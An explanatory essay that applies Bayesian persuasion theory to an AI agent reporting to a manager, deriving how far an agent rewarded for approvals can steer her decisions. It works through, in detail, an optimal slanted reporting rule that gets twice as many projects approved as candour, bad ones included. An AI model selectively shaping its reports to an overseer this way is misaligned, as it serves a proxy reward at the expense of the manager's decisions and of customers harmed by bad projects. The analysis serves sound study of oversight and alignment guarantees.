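# How far a better-informed AI agent can steer a rational principal: the limits set by Bayesian persuasion

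## The model: an informed agent, a principal and Bayes' rule

Bayesian persuasion is the branch of economic theory that studies how one party can influence another's decision purely by choosing what she learns. The decision-maker knows that the other party has a stake in the outcome, understands how her information is produced, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Economists developed the theory with prosecutors, lobbyists and salespeople in mind, but it applies with little change to an AI system that works for someone who cannot check everything it does.

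Suppose an AI agent runs a firm's projects. It has read the code, the test results and the customer data, and it knows which projects are good. The manager has seen none of this, and she approves or rejects each project after getting a report on it. Suppose also that whatever shaped the agent's behaviour rewarded it for approvals. How often can the agent get her to approve a project that she would have rejected had she known what it knows?

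Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* describes an agency whose coding agents have worked unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours at a stretch, and for several days on larger projects. Staff write the requirements first. The agents then divide the work, test it against those requirements and review each other's output. Some clients want to see what the agents "reasoned". The case illustrates only the gap in knowledge between agent and principal, because nothing in the article suggests that the agents slant their reports.

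### Why the gap costs the principal something

Economists call the person who delegates the principal and the party acting for her the agent. Laffont and Martimort (2001) argue in *The Theory of Incentives I* that problems between them require both conflicting objectives and private information. If the agent had no private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled it perfectly, even if their aims differed. The two would face only a coordination problem if the agent had private information but shared her aims. Private information can concern what the agent does ("moral hazard") or what it knows ("adverse selection"). The manager's problem is of the second kind.

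*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this to agents built on language models. It uses the standard term agency loss for the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one she gets, and gives reasons why such agents will nearly always hold private information. An agent works from a limited context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time, and the principal has not seen what passed through that window. The agent's parameters influence what it does in ways that are very hard to reverse-engineer. Its explanation for a decision is typically reconstructed after the fact, and the principal usually does not see the reasoning that came before the decision.

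LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, sets a looser condition, under which either a misaligned objective or an information gap can cause a problem by itself. For reporting, the stricter condition that requires both seems right. An agent that wanted exactly what the manager wants, and could report to her without effort or expense, would tell her everything, and she would decide as well as if she had done the work herself. LaCroix is more helpful on where the conflict comes from. On this account, an AI agent starts with no values of its own, and people program its objective but cannot specify it completely. Approval is an easy proxy for good work, and an agent trained on that proxy ends up with a payoff that differs from the manager's. Saying that the agent "wants" approval is shorthand for its having that payoff.

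The manager's veto may protect her very little, for reasons Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens. In their model, the principal and her subordinate each have some independent chance of learning what the candidate projects are worth. When she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. When she is not, she approves his proposal, because she could easily do worse on her own. If she is informed one time in ten and he nine times in ten, his proposal decides 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and her own judgement decides 10%, although she could have overruled him every time.

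An informed subordinate in that model proposes his favourite project. The theory of persuasion goes further and studies which reports the agent should plan to send, given that the principal will respond sensibly to whatever she hears. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, contrasts this with contract theory. A designer of contracts or mechanisms takes as given who knows what and changes the rules of the game, while a designer of information takes the game as given and changes who knows what. The agent in the firm is a designer of information.

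### The parts of the model

The state is the fact that matters for the decision but that the principal does not know. For the manager, it is whether a project is good or bad. The model does not require anyone to know the whole truth. Kamenica points out that we can redefine the state as the result of the most informative investigation the agent could carry out, so "good" may mean only "good on the best evidence the agent could gather".

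The manager's prior is the probability she gives to a state before she sees a report. She and the agent both start with a prior of 0.3 that a project is good, which corresponds to 30 good projects out of 100.

A reporting rule (called a "signal" in the literature) gives the probability that the agent sends each possible report in each state. In the courtroom example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor sets his rule by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. An AI agent sets its rule by choosing which tests to run, which logs to attach and what to put in the summary. Nobody has to write the rule down. Rauba and colleagues treat an agent as a policy, a learned decision rule that turns the agent's context into output, and any fixed policy implies some probability of each report in each state.

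The agent first settles on a rule for generating reports, and the principal learns what the rule is. Chance then determines the state, the rule generates a report, and the principal reads it and acts. The basic model therefore includes commitment: the agent cannot depart from a rule the principal already knows. A real agent may know the state before it designs its reports, and Kamenica uses school grades to explain why the analysis can still hold in that case. A school may know every student's ability before it fixes its grading policy, but the analysis still applies if the policy is public and there are many students. An agent that reports on a long series of projects is in much the same position.

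The payoffs also follow Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, in which the judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, the prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction whatever the truth, and both start from a 0.3 probability of guilt. In the approval example, the manager gets 1 for approving a good project or rejecting a bad one, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1 whenever she approves. If she thinks a project is good with probability *p*, her expected payoff is *p* from approving and 1 − *p* from rejecting, so she approves when *p* is at least 0.5, the approval threshold. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, which here means approving.

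Without a report, the manager rejects everything and is right 70% of the time, so her uninformed payoff is 0.7. If she knew every state, she would always be right and her payoff would be 1. The difference, 0.3, is the value of full information to her.

### One update, worked through

Suppose the agent recommends 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The manager knows this, and a recommendation lands on her desk. The probability she should now hold is her posterior, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

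P(good | recommended) = P(recommended | good) × P(good) / P(recommended)

= (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The agent recommends 24 of the 30 good projects and 14 of the 70 bad ones, so 24 of the 38 recommended projects are good. The principal's posterior for these is above the threshold, and she approves them. The agent does not recommend the other 62 projects. Only 6 of those are good, so her posterior for them is about 0.10 and she rejects them.

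A quicker way to get the same figure is to use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a report is in one state than in the other. A recommendation is four times as probable for a good project as for a bad one (0.8 against 0.2). Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by four gives odds of 12 to 7, or a probability of 0.63.

### Why the average posterior equals the prior

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior: 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30. Bayes' rule guarantees this whatever the numbers.

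Let *p* be the prior that a project is good. For each report *s*, let *a*(*s*) be the probability that the agent sends *s* about a good project and *b*(*s*) the probability that it sends *s* about a bad one. Then:

1. Report *s* arrives with probability *q*(*s*) = *p* × *a*(*s*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*(*s*).
2. By Bayes' rule the posterior after *s* is *p* × *a*(*s*) / *q*(*s*).
3. The average posterior is the sum over all reports of *q*(*s*) × [*p* × *a*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]. The *q*(*s*) cancels and leaves *p* times the sum of all the *a*(*s*).
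4. The agent must send some report about a good project, so the *a*(*s*) add up to 1, and the average is *p*.

With more than two states, the same calculation applies to each state separately. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors Bayes plausible when their average, weighted by the probability of each, equals the prior.

The proof depends mainly on steps 3 and 4. In step 3, one *q*(*s*) is the actual frequency of the report and the other is the frequency the principal divides by. They cancel only if she has the right prior and knows the agent's reporting rule. Step 4 needs a complete list of reports, including silence. An agent that keeps quiet about weak projects gains nothing on average against a manager who reads the silence correctly.

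The result applies only to the average over good and bad projects together. Under the 80/20 rule, her posterior averages about 0.52 across the good projects, about 0.20 across the bad ones, and 0.30 across all projects. So reports do move her, usually towards the truth, but the agent cannot choose a rule that makes her more optimistic about its projects as a whole.

### What the result leaves open

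Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse: for any set of posteriors whose weighted average is the prior, some reporting rule produces it. Under that rule, the probability of sending a report in a given state is the desired posterior for that state, times how often that posterior should occur, divided by the state's prior probability. Suppose the agent wants the manager to end up at 0.9 a quarter of the time and at 0.1 otherwise. It should then send the favourable report for 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 75% of good projects and for 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.7, or about 3.6%, of bad ones.

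Bayes' rule therefore fixes the mean of her beliefs but lets the agent choose their spread. Her actions depend on the spread, as a few rules for the approval example show.

| What the agent does | Her posteriors, and how often | Average | Projects she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the same report about every project | 0.30 always | 0.30 | 0% |
| Recommends two thirds of good projects and 43% of bad ones | 0.40 (50%), 0.20 (50%) | 0.30 | 0% |
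| Recommends 75% of good projects and 3.6% of bad ones | 0.90 (25%), 0.10 (75%) | 0.30 | 25% |
| Reveals the state every time | 1 (30%), 0 (70%) | 0.30 | 30% |
| Recommends 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones | 0.63 (38%), 0.10 (62%) | 0.30 | 38% |

In the last two rows, the agent gets more approvals from the 80/20 rule than from complete candour, without deceiving the manager about anything. She knows that 14 of the 38 projects she approves are bad, but she cannot tell which 14, and a 63% chance that a project is good is enough for her to approve it. With a different rule, the agent could get more than 38% of projects approved.

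The threshold makes this possible. Suppose instead that the manager gave each project a budget in proportion to her posterior, and that the agent's payoff were the size of the budget. The average budget would be 0.3 of the maximum under every reporting rule, so the agent would gain nothing by choosing one over another. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the general point with their example of a prosecutor and a judge: the prosecutor may benefit as long as the judge's action is not linear in her beliefs, and a yes-or-no decision is not.

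### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion predates the name. Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied the dynamics of arms-control negotiations, using a model where players who do not know which game they are in must learn from what the others do. Their reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency were much cited but very hard to get hold of until Aumann and Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995) collected them. In the simplest version, two opponents play the same game repeatedly and only one of them knows which game it is. Each time he exploits his knowledge, his moves reveal some of it. Sorin, a game theorist who reviewed the book, singles out the "splitting lemma", which shows that the informed player can steer his opponent's beliefs along any path where the expected next belief always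 equals the current one. This is the converse result above, in a setting with many rounds. In the long run, the informed player can then secure the concave closure of the payoff he would get by revealing nothing, which is the smallest concave function on or above that payoff.

Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge the debt, and also an earlier paper by Brocas and Carrillo (2007) on a sender who controls a sequence of two-valued signals. They explain that a theory of repeated conflict fits a single conversation because the informed player's early moves don't affect his long-run average payoff, so they serve only as signals. Their own contribution was to treat the problem for any finite set of states and any preferences, and to identify when a sender can gain.

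Outside economics, the identity is also known as "Conservation of Expected Evidence", the title of an August 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Conservation of Expected Evidence*, concludes that a true Bayesian can seek evidence only to test a theory, not to confirm it. That advice is for people who gather evidence. Economists applied the identity to people who supply evidence, where it is less reassuring, because a supplier who cannot raise the average belief can still choose how beliefs are spread around it.

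### What the result assumes

The proof and the table describe an idealised manager and an idealised agent. Real ones may break any of these assumptions:

- The agent sticks to its reporting rule and the manager knows the rule. Without that, its messages may be cheap talk: costless, impossible to verify, and subject to no rule at all.
- There is one report and one decision. She does not wait for more evidence, and the agent does not get to try again.
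- Her prior is correct, and so is her understanding of what the agent is after and what the reported facts mean.
- She updates correctly and then picks the action that is best for her. People often give the prior too little weight (base-rate neglect), or count several reports from one source as if they were independent (correlation neglect).
- She reads everything she receives. A busy manager may read only as much as is worth her time, while updating correctly on what she does read, which economists call rational inattention.

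## How often an agent can change a rational principal's decision

When all of these assumptions hold, the agent's best rule in the approval example gets exactly 60% of projects approved, although the manager knows that only 30% are good. Complete candour would get half as many approved.

### The best rule for the approval example

The 80/20 rule recommends 24 good projects and 14 bad ones out of every 100. Two changes turn it into the best rule.

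1. Recommend every good project. The 80/20 rule holds back 6 of the 30. Adding them raises approvals from 38 to 44, and it also raises the manager's posterior for a recommended project from 0.63 to 30/44, or about 0.68.
2. Recommend more bad projects. A posterior of 0.68 is higher than the agent needs, since she approves at 0.5. It can keep adding bad projects to the recommended pile until they make up half of it. The pile holds 30 good projects, so there is room for 30 of the 70 bad ones.

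If the agent recommends every good project and a share *b* of the bad ones, the principal's posterior probability that a recommended project is good is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*b*). This is at least 0.5 when *b* is at most 3/7 (about 43%). At 3/7, the agent recommends 60 projects and she approves them all. She rejects the other 40, which she knows are all bad.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge, the prosecutor's optimal investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but still convicts 60% of all defendants.

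The agent can do this without lying or randomizing. "Passed the acceptance tests" is a true report, and it has the intended effect if every good project and 43% of the bad ones pass the chosen tests. Kamenica notes that when there is a continuum of states and only a few possible actions, a sender can do just as well with a rule that has no randomness. If projects varied smoothly in quality, the agent could recommend every project above a cutoff set low enough to let in the right number of bad ones.

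If the agent recommended 45% of the bad projects, the principal's posterior after a recommendation would be 0.488 and she would reject everything. If it recommended 40%, it would still get 58 approvals. An agent that is unsure of her prior or her threshold therefore has a reason to stay well below the limit.

### The limit: prior divided by threshold

The same reasoning gives a limit for any yes-or-no decision of this kind. Let *p* be the prior that a project is good, *t* the approval threshold and *A* the probability that the principal approves.

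1. Whenever she approves, her posterior is at least *t*.
2. Approvals therefore contribute at least *t* × *A* to her average posterior.
3. Rejections contribute zero or more.
4. Her average posterior is *p*, so *t* × *A* is at most *p*, and *A* is at most *p*/*t*.

The agent reaches this limit by recommending every good project and a share *p*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *p*)) of the bad ones. If the prior is at or above the threshold, the principal approves every project without a report, so the limit is 100%.

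Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, describe the constraint as a probability budget. If 30 of 100 projects are good, the principal's probabilities that each project is good must add up to 30. The principal approves a project only if its probability is at least 0.5, so the agent can get at most 60 approved. A candid agent gets only 30 approved, because it raises the probability to 1 for each good project when 0.5 would be enough.

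| Prior | Threshold | Approved with no report | Approved under full disclosure | Approved under the agent's best rule | Bad projects it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0% | 30% | 60% | 43% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0% | 45% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 0% | 30% | 33% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the agent can get at most twice as many approvals as it would by disclosing everything. This adds few approvals when good projects are rare and many when the manager is already close to approving. A higher threshold limits the agent much more. At 0.9, it can get only one bad project approved for every nine good ones. In the last row, the manager approves by default, so the agent does best by telling her nothing.

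The proof uses only Bayes' rule and the principal's knowledge of the reporting rule, so the limit does not depend on how clever the agent is, how much it knows or how long its reports are. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can commit to a rule does at least as well as in any other communication game, including those where he is free to say anything. An agent that is not bound by its rule therefore cannot exceed 60% either, provided the manager understands how it behaves.

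The formula also applies when the informed party means well. Kamenica describes a model of speed traps by the economist Edward Lazear, in which the police want drivers to slow down and choose how predictable their patrols are. Suppose 10 officers patrol 100 miles of road, each watching one mile, and the fine is five times what a driver gains by speeding over a mile. Drivers then obey the limit wherever the chance of meeting an officer is at least 20%. If the officers always watch the same 10 miles, drivers slow down only there. If they might be anywhere, the chance is 10% on every mile and everyone speeds. If the police announce that they patrol at random within a particular 50 miles, the chance there is 20% and drivers obey on all 50. The formula gives the same share, since the prior divided by the threshold is 0.1/0.2, or 50%.

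An agent has more room to persuade when the principal can say yes in several ways. Aybas and Turkel study a decision-maker with a safe default and several risky options, each right in a different state. Suppose the manager can adopt one of four plans or none. Exactly one plan is right, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and she adopts a plan only if she is at least 80% sure of it. The agent wants her to adopt a plan, no matter which. If it can send only two different reports, their formula implies that she adopts a plan at most 0.4/0.8, or 50%, of the time. With three reports, the agent succeeds every time. Each report names one of the three likeliest plans, and the agent spreads the cases where the fourth plan is right across the three reports in proportion to those plans' probabilities, which leaves her 90% sure of whichever plan it names. Always naming the right plan would also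 lead her to adopt one every time, but it would take four reports.

### The concave closure

The limit of *p*/*t* applies when approval is right in one state and the agent's payoff depends only on approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method covers any payoffs. Any set of posteriors that averages to the prior is attainable (part of their Proposition 1), so the agent can choose the posteriors it wants and then work out which rule produces them. In the approval example, it wants a posterior of 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. By the formula in the previous section, it achieves this by sending the favourable report for 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 100% of good projects and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 of bad ones.

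By Proposition 1, the agent also never needs more possible reports than the manager has actions. If several different reports would all lead the manager to approve, the agent can replace them with the single word "approve". Her posterior after that word is an average of posteriors that were all at least 0.5, so she still approves. Asking the agent for a yes or no therefore does not reduce its influence over a single decision.

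We can find the best posteriors by plotting the agent's payoff on the vertical axis against the manager's posterior on the horizontal axis. The payoff is 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up. A rule with two reports gives two points on this graph. The height at the prior of the straight line joining them is the agent's average payoff, because the weights that average the two posteriors to the prior also average the two payoffs.

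- Complete candour joins the point at posterior 0 to the point at posterior 1. Above 0.3, the line has a height of 0.3.
- The 80/20 rule joins the points at 0.10 and 0.63, and the height is 0.38.
- The best rule joins the point at 0 to the corner of the step at 0.5, and the height is 0.6.

Doing this for every prior gives the concave closure. In the example, it rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The gap between the closure and the step function below it is the agent's gain from being able to inform her. This gain is 0.6 at a prior of 0.3, 0.9 at a prior of 0.45, and zero from 0.5 onwards.

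Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019), in *The Persuasion Duality*, compute the closure using straight lines that never fall below the payoff graph. The line that is lowest at the prior gives the closure's value there. They treat the states as raw materials, the prior as the stock of them, and the line as a set of prices. In the approval example, the line rises from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 2 at a posterior of 1, so a good project is worth two approvals and a bad one nothing. A project with posterior *m* is therefore worth 2*m*, which is never less than the agent's payoff from it. No rule can earn more than the stock is worth, which is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Their result also shows that an optimal rule uses only posteriors where the price equals the payoff. Here these are 0 and 0.5, so every rule that reaches 60% is equivalent to the one above, apart from its wording.

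### When the agent gains nothing, and when candour pays

The shape of the payoff graph determines whether the agent can gain by giving the principal information. If the graph is a straight line, as in the earlier budget example, every reporting rule gives the agent the same average payoff. If the graph bends downwards (is concave), information can only hurt the agent. For example, if its payoff is the square root of the budget, measured as a share of the maximum, the agent averages about 0.55 by reporting nothing and 0.30 by revealing everything. If the graph bends upwards, full disclosure is best. If the payoff is the square of the budget, the agent averages 0.09 by reporting nothing and 0.30 by revealing everything.

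The step in the approval example is neither concave nor convex. For such cases, Kamenica and Gentzkow give a test that does not require a graph. The agent can gain only if there is some belief at which it would rather the principal act on that belief than on her prior. If there is, and she clearly prefers her current choice to the alternatives, the agent can always gain. Her clear preference helps the agent because bad news then does not change her choice. The manager already rejects a project that is 30% likely to be good, and she would still reject it at 10% or zero, so the agent can offset good news about some projects with bad news about others without losing any approvals.

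When there are finitely many actions, the principal clearly prefers one of them at almost every prior. But Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that the agent's gain from persuasion can become arbitrarily small as the number of actions grows, so an agent may gain less when the principal chooses among many finely graded responses.

The agent's uncertainty about the manager's threshold can also remove its gain from persuasion. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2022) discusses a receiver whose outside option only she knows. The sender's payoff at a given posterior is the chance that her threshold lies below it. If the agent thinks the manager's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that chance equals the posterior itself. The payoff graph is therefore a straight line, and the agent expects a 30% approval rate however it reports.

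Full disclosure can be the agent's best rule even when the graph does not bend upwards throughout. Dworczak and Kolotilin give the exact condition. For any belief, they average the payoffs the agent would get if the principal were certain of each state, using the belief as the weights. Full disclosure is optimal exactly when this average is never below the payoff at the belief itself. On the graph, this means that the straight line joining the two ends never falls below the payoff. The approval example fails this test at 0.5, where the line is at 0.5 and the payoff is 1. Now suppose the manager fully approves only projects she is certain are good, and authorises a pilot, worth 0.4 to the agent, when her posterior is at least 0.5. The line is then above the pilot's payoff, so the agent does best to reveal everything. If the pilot were worth 0.6, the agent would again do best to mix some bad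 projects with good ones.

### Certainty after a rejection, indifference after an approval

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, well beyond the courtroom example, the agent's best rule leaves the principal certain she is right whenever she takes the action the agent likes least. In the approval example, she never rejects a good project, because the agent would do better to recommend it. Doing so would gain an approval and make the agent's recommendations more credible.

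When the principal takes an action the agent prefers, she is usually indifferent between that action and another. If she strictly preferred to follow a recommendation, the agent could recommend a few more bad projects and she would still go along. The proof sets aside an unusual case in which the agent is itself indifferent between two actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells some customers that a model is wrong for them, which gives him enough credibility that the remaining customers are just willing to buy.

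The result does not depend on the assumption that an indifferent manager approves, since a manager who insisted on a posterior of 0.51 would still approve up to 59% of projects. Uncertainty about her threshold matters more, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the receiver need not be left exactly indifferent when she has private information. If the agent knows only that her threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely, it does best by aiming for a posterior of 0.6, which is enough in every case. It then gets 50% of projects approved, and 60% of the projects it recommends are good.

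### Why closer alignment can mean less information

Kamenica and Gentzkow find that as the agent's and principal's preferences come closer together, the agent is always at least as well off, but its reports may become more or less informative.

As a manager's preferences move closer to the agent's, she learns less from its reports. If she approves a project only when it is at least 90% likely to be good, the agent has to separate good projects from bad ones almost completely to get any approvals. She then approves 33% of projects, and 90% of those are good. If her threshold falls to 50%, she approves 60% of projects, but only half of those are good. At a threshold of 30%, she approves every project, even if the agent reports nothing.

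The result is different when the agent's interests move towards the manager's. Suppose the agent's payoff is 1 for an approval plus *r* times the manager's payoff. Getting a bad project approved lowers the manager's payoff by 1, so the agent's net gain is 1 − *r*. If *r* is below 1, the agent's best rule is still to recommend 3/7 of the bad projects. If *r* is above 1, it reports truthfully. An agent that gives the manager's interests 90% of the weight it gives to approval therefore reports the same way as one that ignores them.

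Curello and Sinander show that in problems with two states, adding a multiple of the principal's payoff to the agent's never makes the agent's best rule less informative. With more states the guarantee is weaker. The rule cannot become strictly less informative, but it may reveal different information rather than more. Even this weaker guarantee can fail if the agent's concern for the principal has diminishing returns, so that it minds her doing badly after some reports more than it values her doing well after others.

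Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example separates two kinds of disagreement. A politician sets a policy between 0 and 1 and wants it to match the state, so she chooses the state's expected value. A lobbyist commissions a study for her to read. He wants the policy to equal *α* times the state plus (1 − *α*) times a fixed target above 1. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one they prefer. The prior fixes the average policy, so the lobbyist can change only how much the policy varies with what she learns. If *V* is the variance of the policy across possible findings, his expected loss is a constant plus (1 − 2*α*) × *V*.

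When *α* is above one half, the lobbyist benefits from a decision that varies more with the facts, so he commissions a study that reveals everything. When *α* is below one half, he commissions nothing. His fixed target doesn't affect this choice, so a lobbyist with an extreme target reveals as much as one with a moderate target and the same *α*.

In this example the lobbyist never gains by commissioning a slanted study, yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that when such studies do benefit the lobbyist, the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyist may be unable to commit to reporting the results undistorted, or the payoffs may differ from the example's.

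## What a rational principal is guaranteed and what she can lose

Kamenica and Gentzkow suspect that people are not fully rational when persuasion systematically harms them. A principal who updates correctly and knows the reporting rule can always ignore the report, so on average she does at least as well as she would by deciding on her prior alone, whatever the agent's goal.

### Why she never falls below her uninformed payoff

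Call the action she would take without any report her default. In the approval example it is rejection.

1. After each report, she picks the action with the highest expected payoff at her new posterior. She therefore gets at least what the default would give her at that posterior.
2. The expected payoff of any fixed action is the sum of its payoffs in each state, weighted by her probabilities for the states. Plotted against her posterior, it is a straight line.
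3. The average height of a straight line over several posteriors is its height at the average posterior, which is the prior. Sticking to the default after every report would therefore give her exactly her uninformed payoff on average.
4. She does at least as well as that after each report, so she does at least as well on average.

This argument does not depend on the agent's aims. Step 3 does require Bayes plausibility, and therefore the assumptions behind it. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a particular report may well lead her to approve a bad project that she would have rejected without it.

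In the approval example, the guarantee is all she gets. For every 100 projects:

| What the agent does | Good projects she rejects | Bad projects she approves | Decisions she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Recommends 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones | 6 | 14 | 80 |
| Follows its best rule | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Reveals the state every time | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under the agent's best rule, the manager reads a report on every project, acts on it, and is right exactly as often as if she had read nothing. She wrongly approves 30 projects instead of wrongly rejecting 30, and her payoff counts the two errors equally. Other people may weigh them differently. Customers harmed by bad projects now face 30 of them instead of none, and the guarantee does not cover those customers.

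The principal gains nothing from the agent's reports. When she rejects, she does what she would have done without a report, and when she approves, she is indifferent between approving and rejecting. Alonso and Câmara (2016) reach the same conclusion in *Persuading Voters* for a single decision-maker and any number of states. The persuader ranks the bad states by how much approval would harm the decision-maker, and mixes the least harmful ones with the good states until she is only just willing to approve.

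The car salesman's customers in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example also end up with no more than the value of not buying. This result assumes that the seller can choose any reporting rule. If he could offer only a limited menu of test drives, he might have to leave them better off than that. The manager also gains something when an agent that is unsure of her threshold aims for a posterior of 0.6. If her threshold is 0.5, she is right about 80 projects in 100.

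### The most she can lose

A perfectly candid agent would give the principal her fully informed expected payoff, and no agent can leave her with a lower expected payoff than she would have uninformed. Compared with a candid agent, one that slants its reports can therefore make her miss out on at most the difference between these two payoffs, which is the value of information.

For any yes-or-no decision, let *p* be the probability that the project is good, *G* what she gains by approving a good project instead of rejecting it, and *L* what she loses by approving a bad one. If she rejects by default, full information is worth *p* × *G* to her, because it lets her approve the good projects. If she approves by default, it is worth (1 − *p*) × *L*, because it lets her reject the bad ones. She chooses the default with the smaller expected loss, so full information is worth the smaller of the two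 amounts.

When *G* and *L* are equal, call that amount the stake. At a prior of 0.3, the principal can lose at most 0.3 times the stake per decision on average. With the same agent and the same reporting rule, that maximum is $3,000 if a wrong decision costs $10,000 and $3 million if it costs $10 million. Bayes' rule limits the loss only as a share of the stake, and losses add up over a series of decisions.

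The share depends on how unsure she was to begin with. At a prior of 0.05 it is 5%, since she would have been right to reject nearly everything. The share peaks at 50% when the prior is 0.5. An agent can do very little harm to a principal who already holds a firm and correct view.

### When deciding without the agent has become costly

The principal is guaranteed only the payoff she could get without the agent's advice, and that payoff can fall. Suppose the firm used to employ reviewers who judged 90 projects in 100 correctly, and it let them go when the agent arrived. With the reviewers, the manager could count on at least 90 correct decisions in 100. Without them, she would get 70 right on her own, and the rule that is best for the agent also gives her 70. The guarantee still holds, but she makes 20 fewer correct decisions in 100 than she did with the reviewers.

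Rejecting a project can also become harmful to her, perhaps because staff sit idle or a deadline slips. Suppose her payoff is 1 from approving a good project, −1 from approving a bad one, and −*c* from any rejection. She then approves when her posterior probability that the project is good is at least (1 − *c*)/2.

| Cost of each rejection | Approval threshold | Projects approved under the agent's best rule | Her average payoff | Her payoff with a candid agent |
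|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 75% | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 100% | −0.40 | 0.02 |

In every row, her payoff equals what she would get by rejecting everything, so the guarantee holds, but the outcome it guarantees is now bad. Her possible loss also grows from 0.30 to 0.42 per decision.

Curello and Sinander find a similar pattern when the sender does not know the receiver's fallback. The sender provides more information if the likely fallbacks improve and less if they worsen. Their proof requires the distribution of fallbacks to have a strictly log-concave density, as the bell curve does. A manager who depends more heavily on the agent is therefore guaranteed a lower payoff and can expect to learn less.

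Persuasion theory takes the fallback as given. In a firm, the fallback depends on whether anyone can still judge a project without the agent, and on whether the firm can afford to turn projects down.

### How far above the floor she can end up

In the approval example, the manager gets exactly the payoff she would get without the agent's information. When one report covers several projects, she can sometimes do better, and Yachbes and Tardos (2026) work out how much better in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*.

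In their model, the state is a string of *n* bits. The AI agent sees the whole string and is committed to a reporting rule. The principal knows the prior over strings, reads the report and guesses every bit. She scores a point for each correct guess, and the agent scores a point for each guess of 1, right or wrong. The approval example is the case *n* = 1, where a 1 stands for a good project and a guess of 1 for an approval.

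Let *R*₀ be the score she expects from guessing on her prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the agent uses a rule that is best for itself, her expected score is at most (*n* + *R*₀)/2. A candid agent would give her a score of *n*, so she gets at most half the value of information. Guessing on the prior is right at least half the time, so *R*₀ is at least *n*/2, and the agent's reports can raise her score by a factor of at most 3/2.

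The proof sets a limit on what the two can score together and then shows that the agent can always take a good part of it:

1. If a bit is 1, she and the agent can both score on it. If it is 0, exactly one of them does, since she is either right or guesses 1. Their joint score is therefore at most *n* plus the expected number of 1s.
2. The agent always has a crude rule available. It draws a decoy string at random from the prior and shows her the true string and the decoy without saying which is which. Any bit that is 1 in either string has at least an even chance of being 1, so she guesses 1.
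3. Under this rule, a bit with prior probability *p* gets a guess of 1 with probability 2*p* − *p*². That is never less than halfway between *p* and the most the agent could get from that bit on its own, which is 2*p* or 1, whichever is smaller.
4. The agent's best rule does at least as well as the crude one. Subtracting the agent's minimum score from the joint limit leaves her at most (*n* + *R*₀)/2.

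When ten projects are each good with probability 0.3, a principal who decides on her prior alone gets 7 right on average. The agent can count on an average of at least 4.5 approvals. Her correct decisions and the agent's approvals add up to at most 13 on average, so she gets at most 8.5 right.

If the ten projects are independent, she gets 7 and gains nothing, because the agent can treat each project as a separate case of the approval example. If the projects are nearly independent, so that no combination of good and bad projects is less likely than 1 − *η* times what independence would imply, her gain is at most *ηn*, where *n* is the number of projects. With *η* at 0.05 and 100 projects, that is at most five more correct decisions.

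Links between projects help her because each report shapes her beliefs about all of them. A report that leaves her undecided about one project may reveal the truth about another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior over six bits that allows only six possible strings, under which she gets 3.1 bits right on average without the agent's help. If the bits were independent, each with the same probability of being 1 as before, the agent could get her to guess 1 for 5.8 bits on average. With the links, it can get only 5, and she gets 3.9 bits right. One of the agent's reports narrows the truth to two strings that differ in only two places, so she knows four bits for certain and guesses 1 for the other two.

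Her score in that example is 39/31 (about 1.26) times her unaided score. The highest possible ratio is therefore between 39/31 and 3/2, and Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open.

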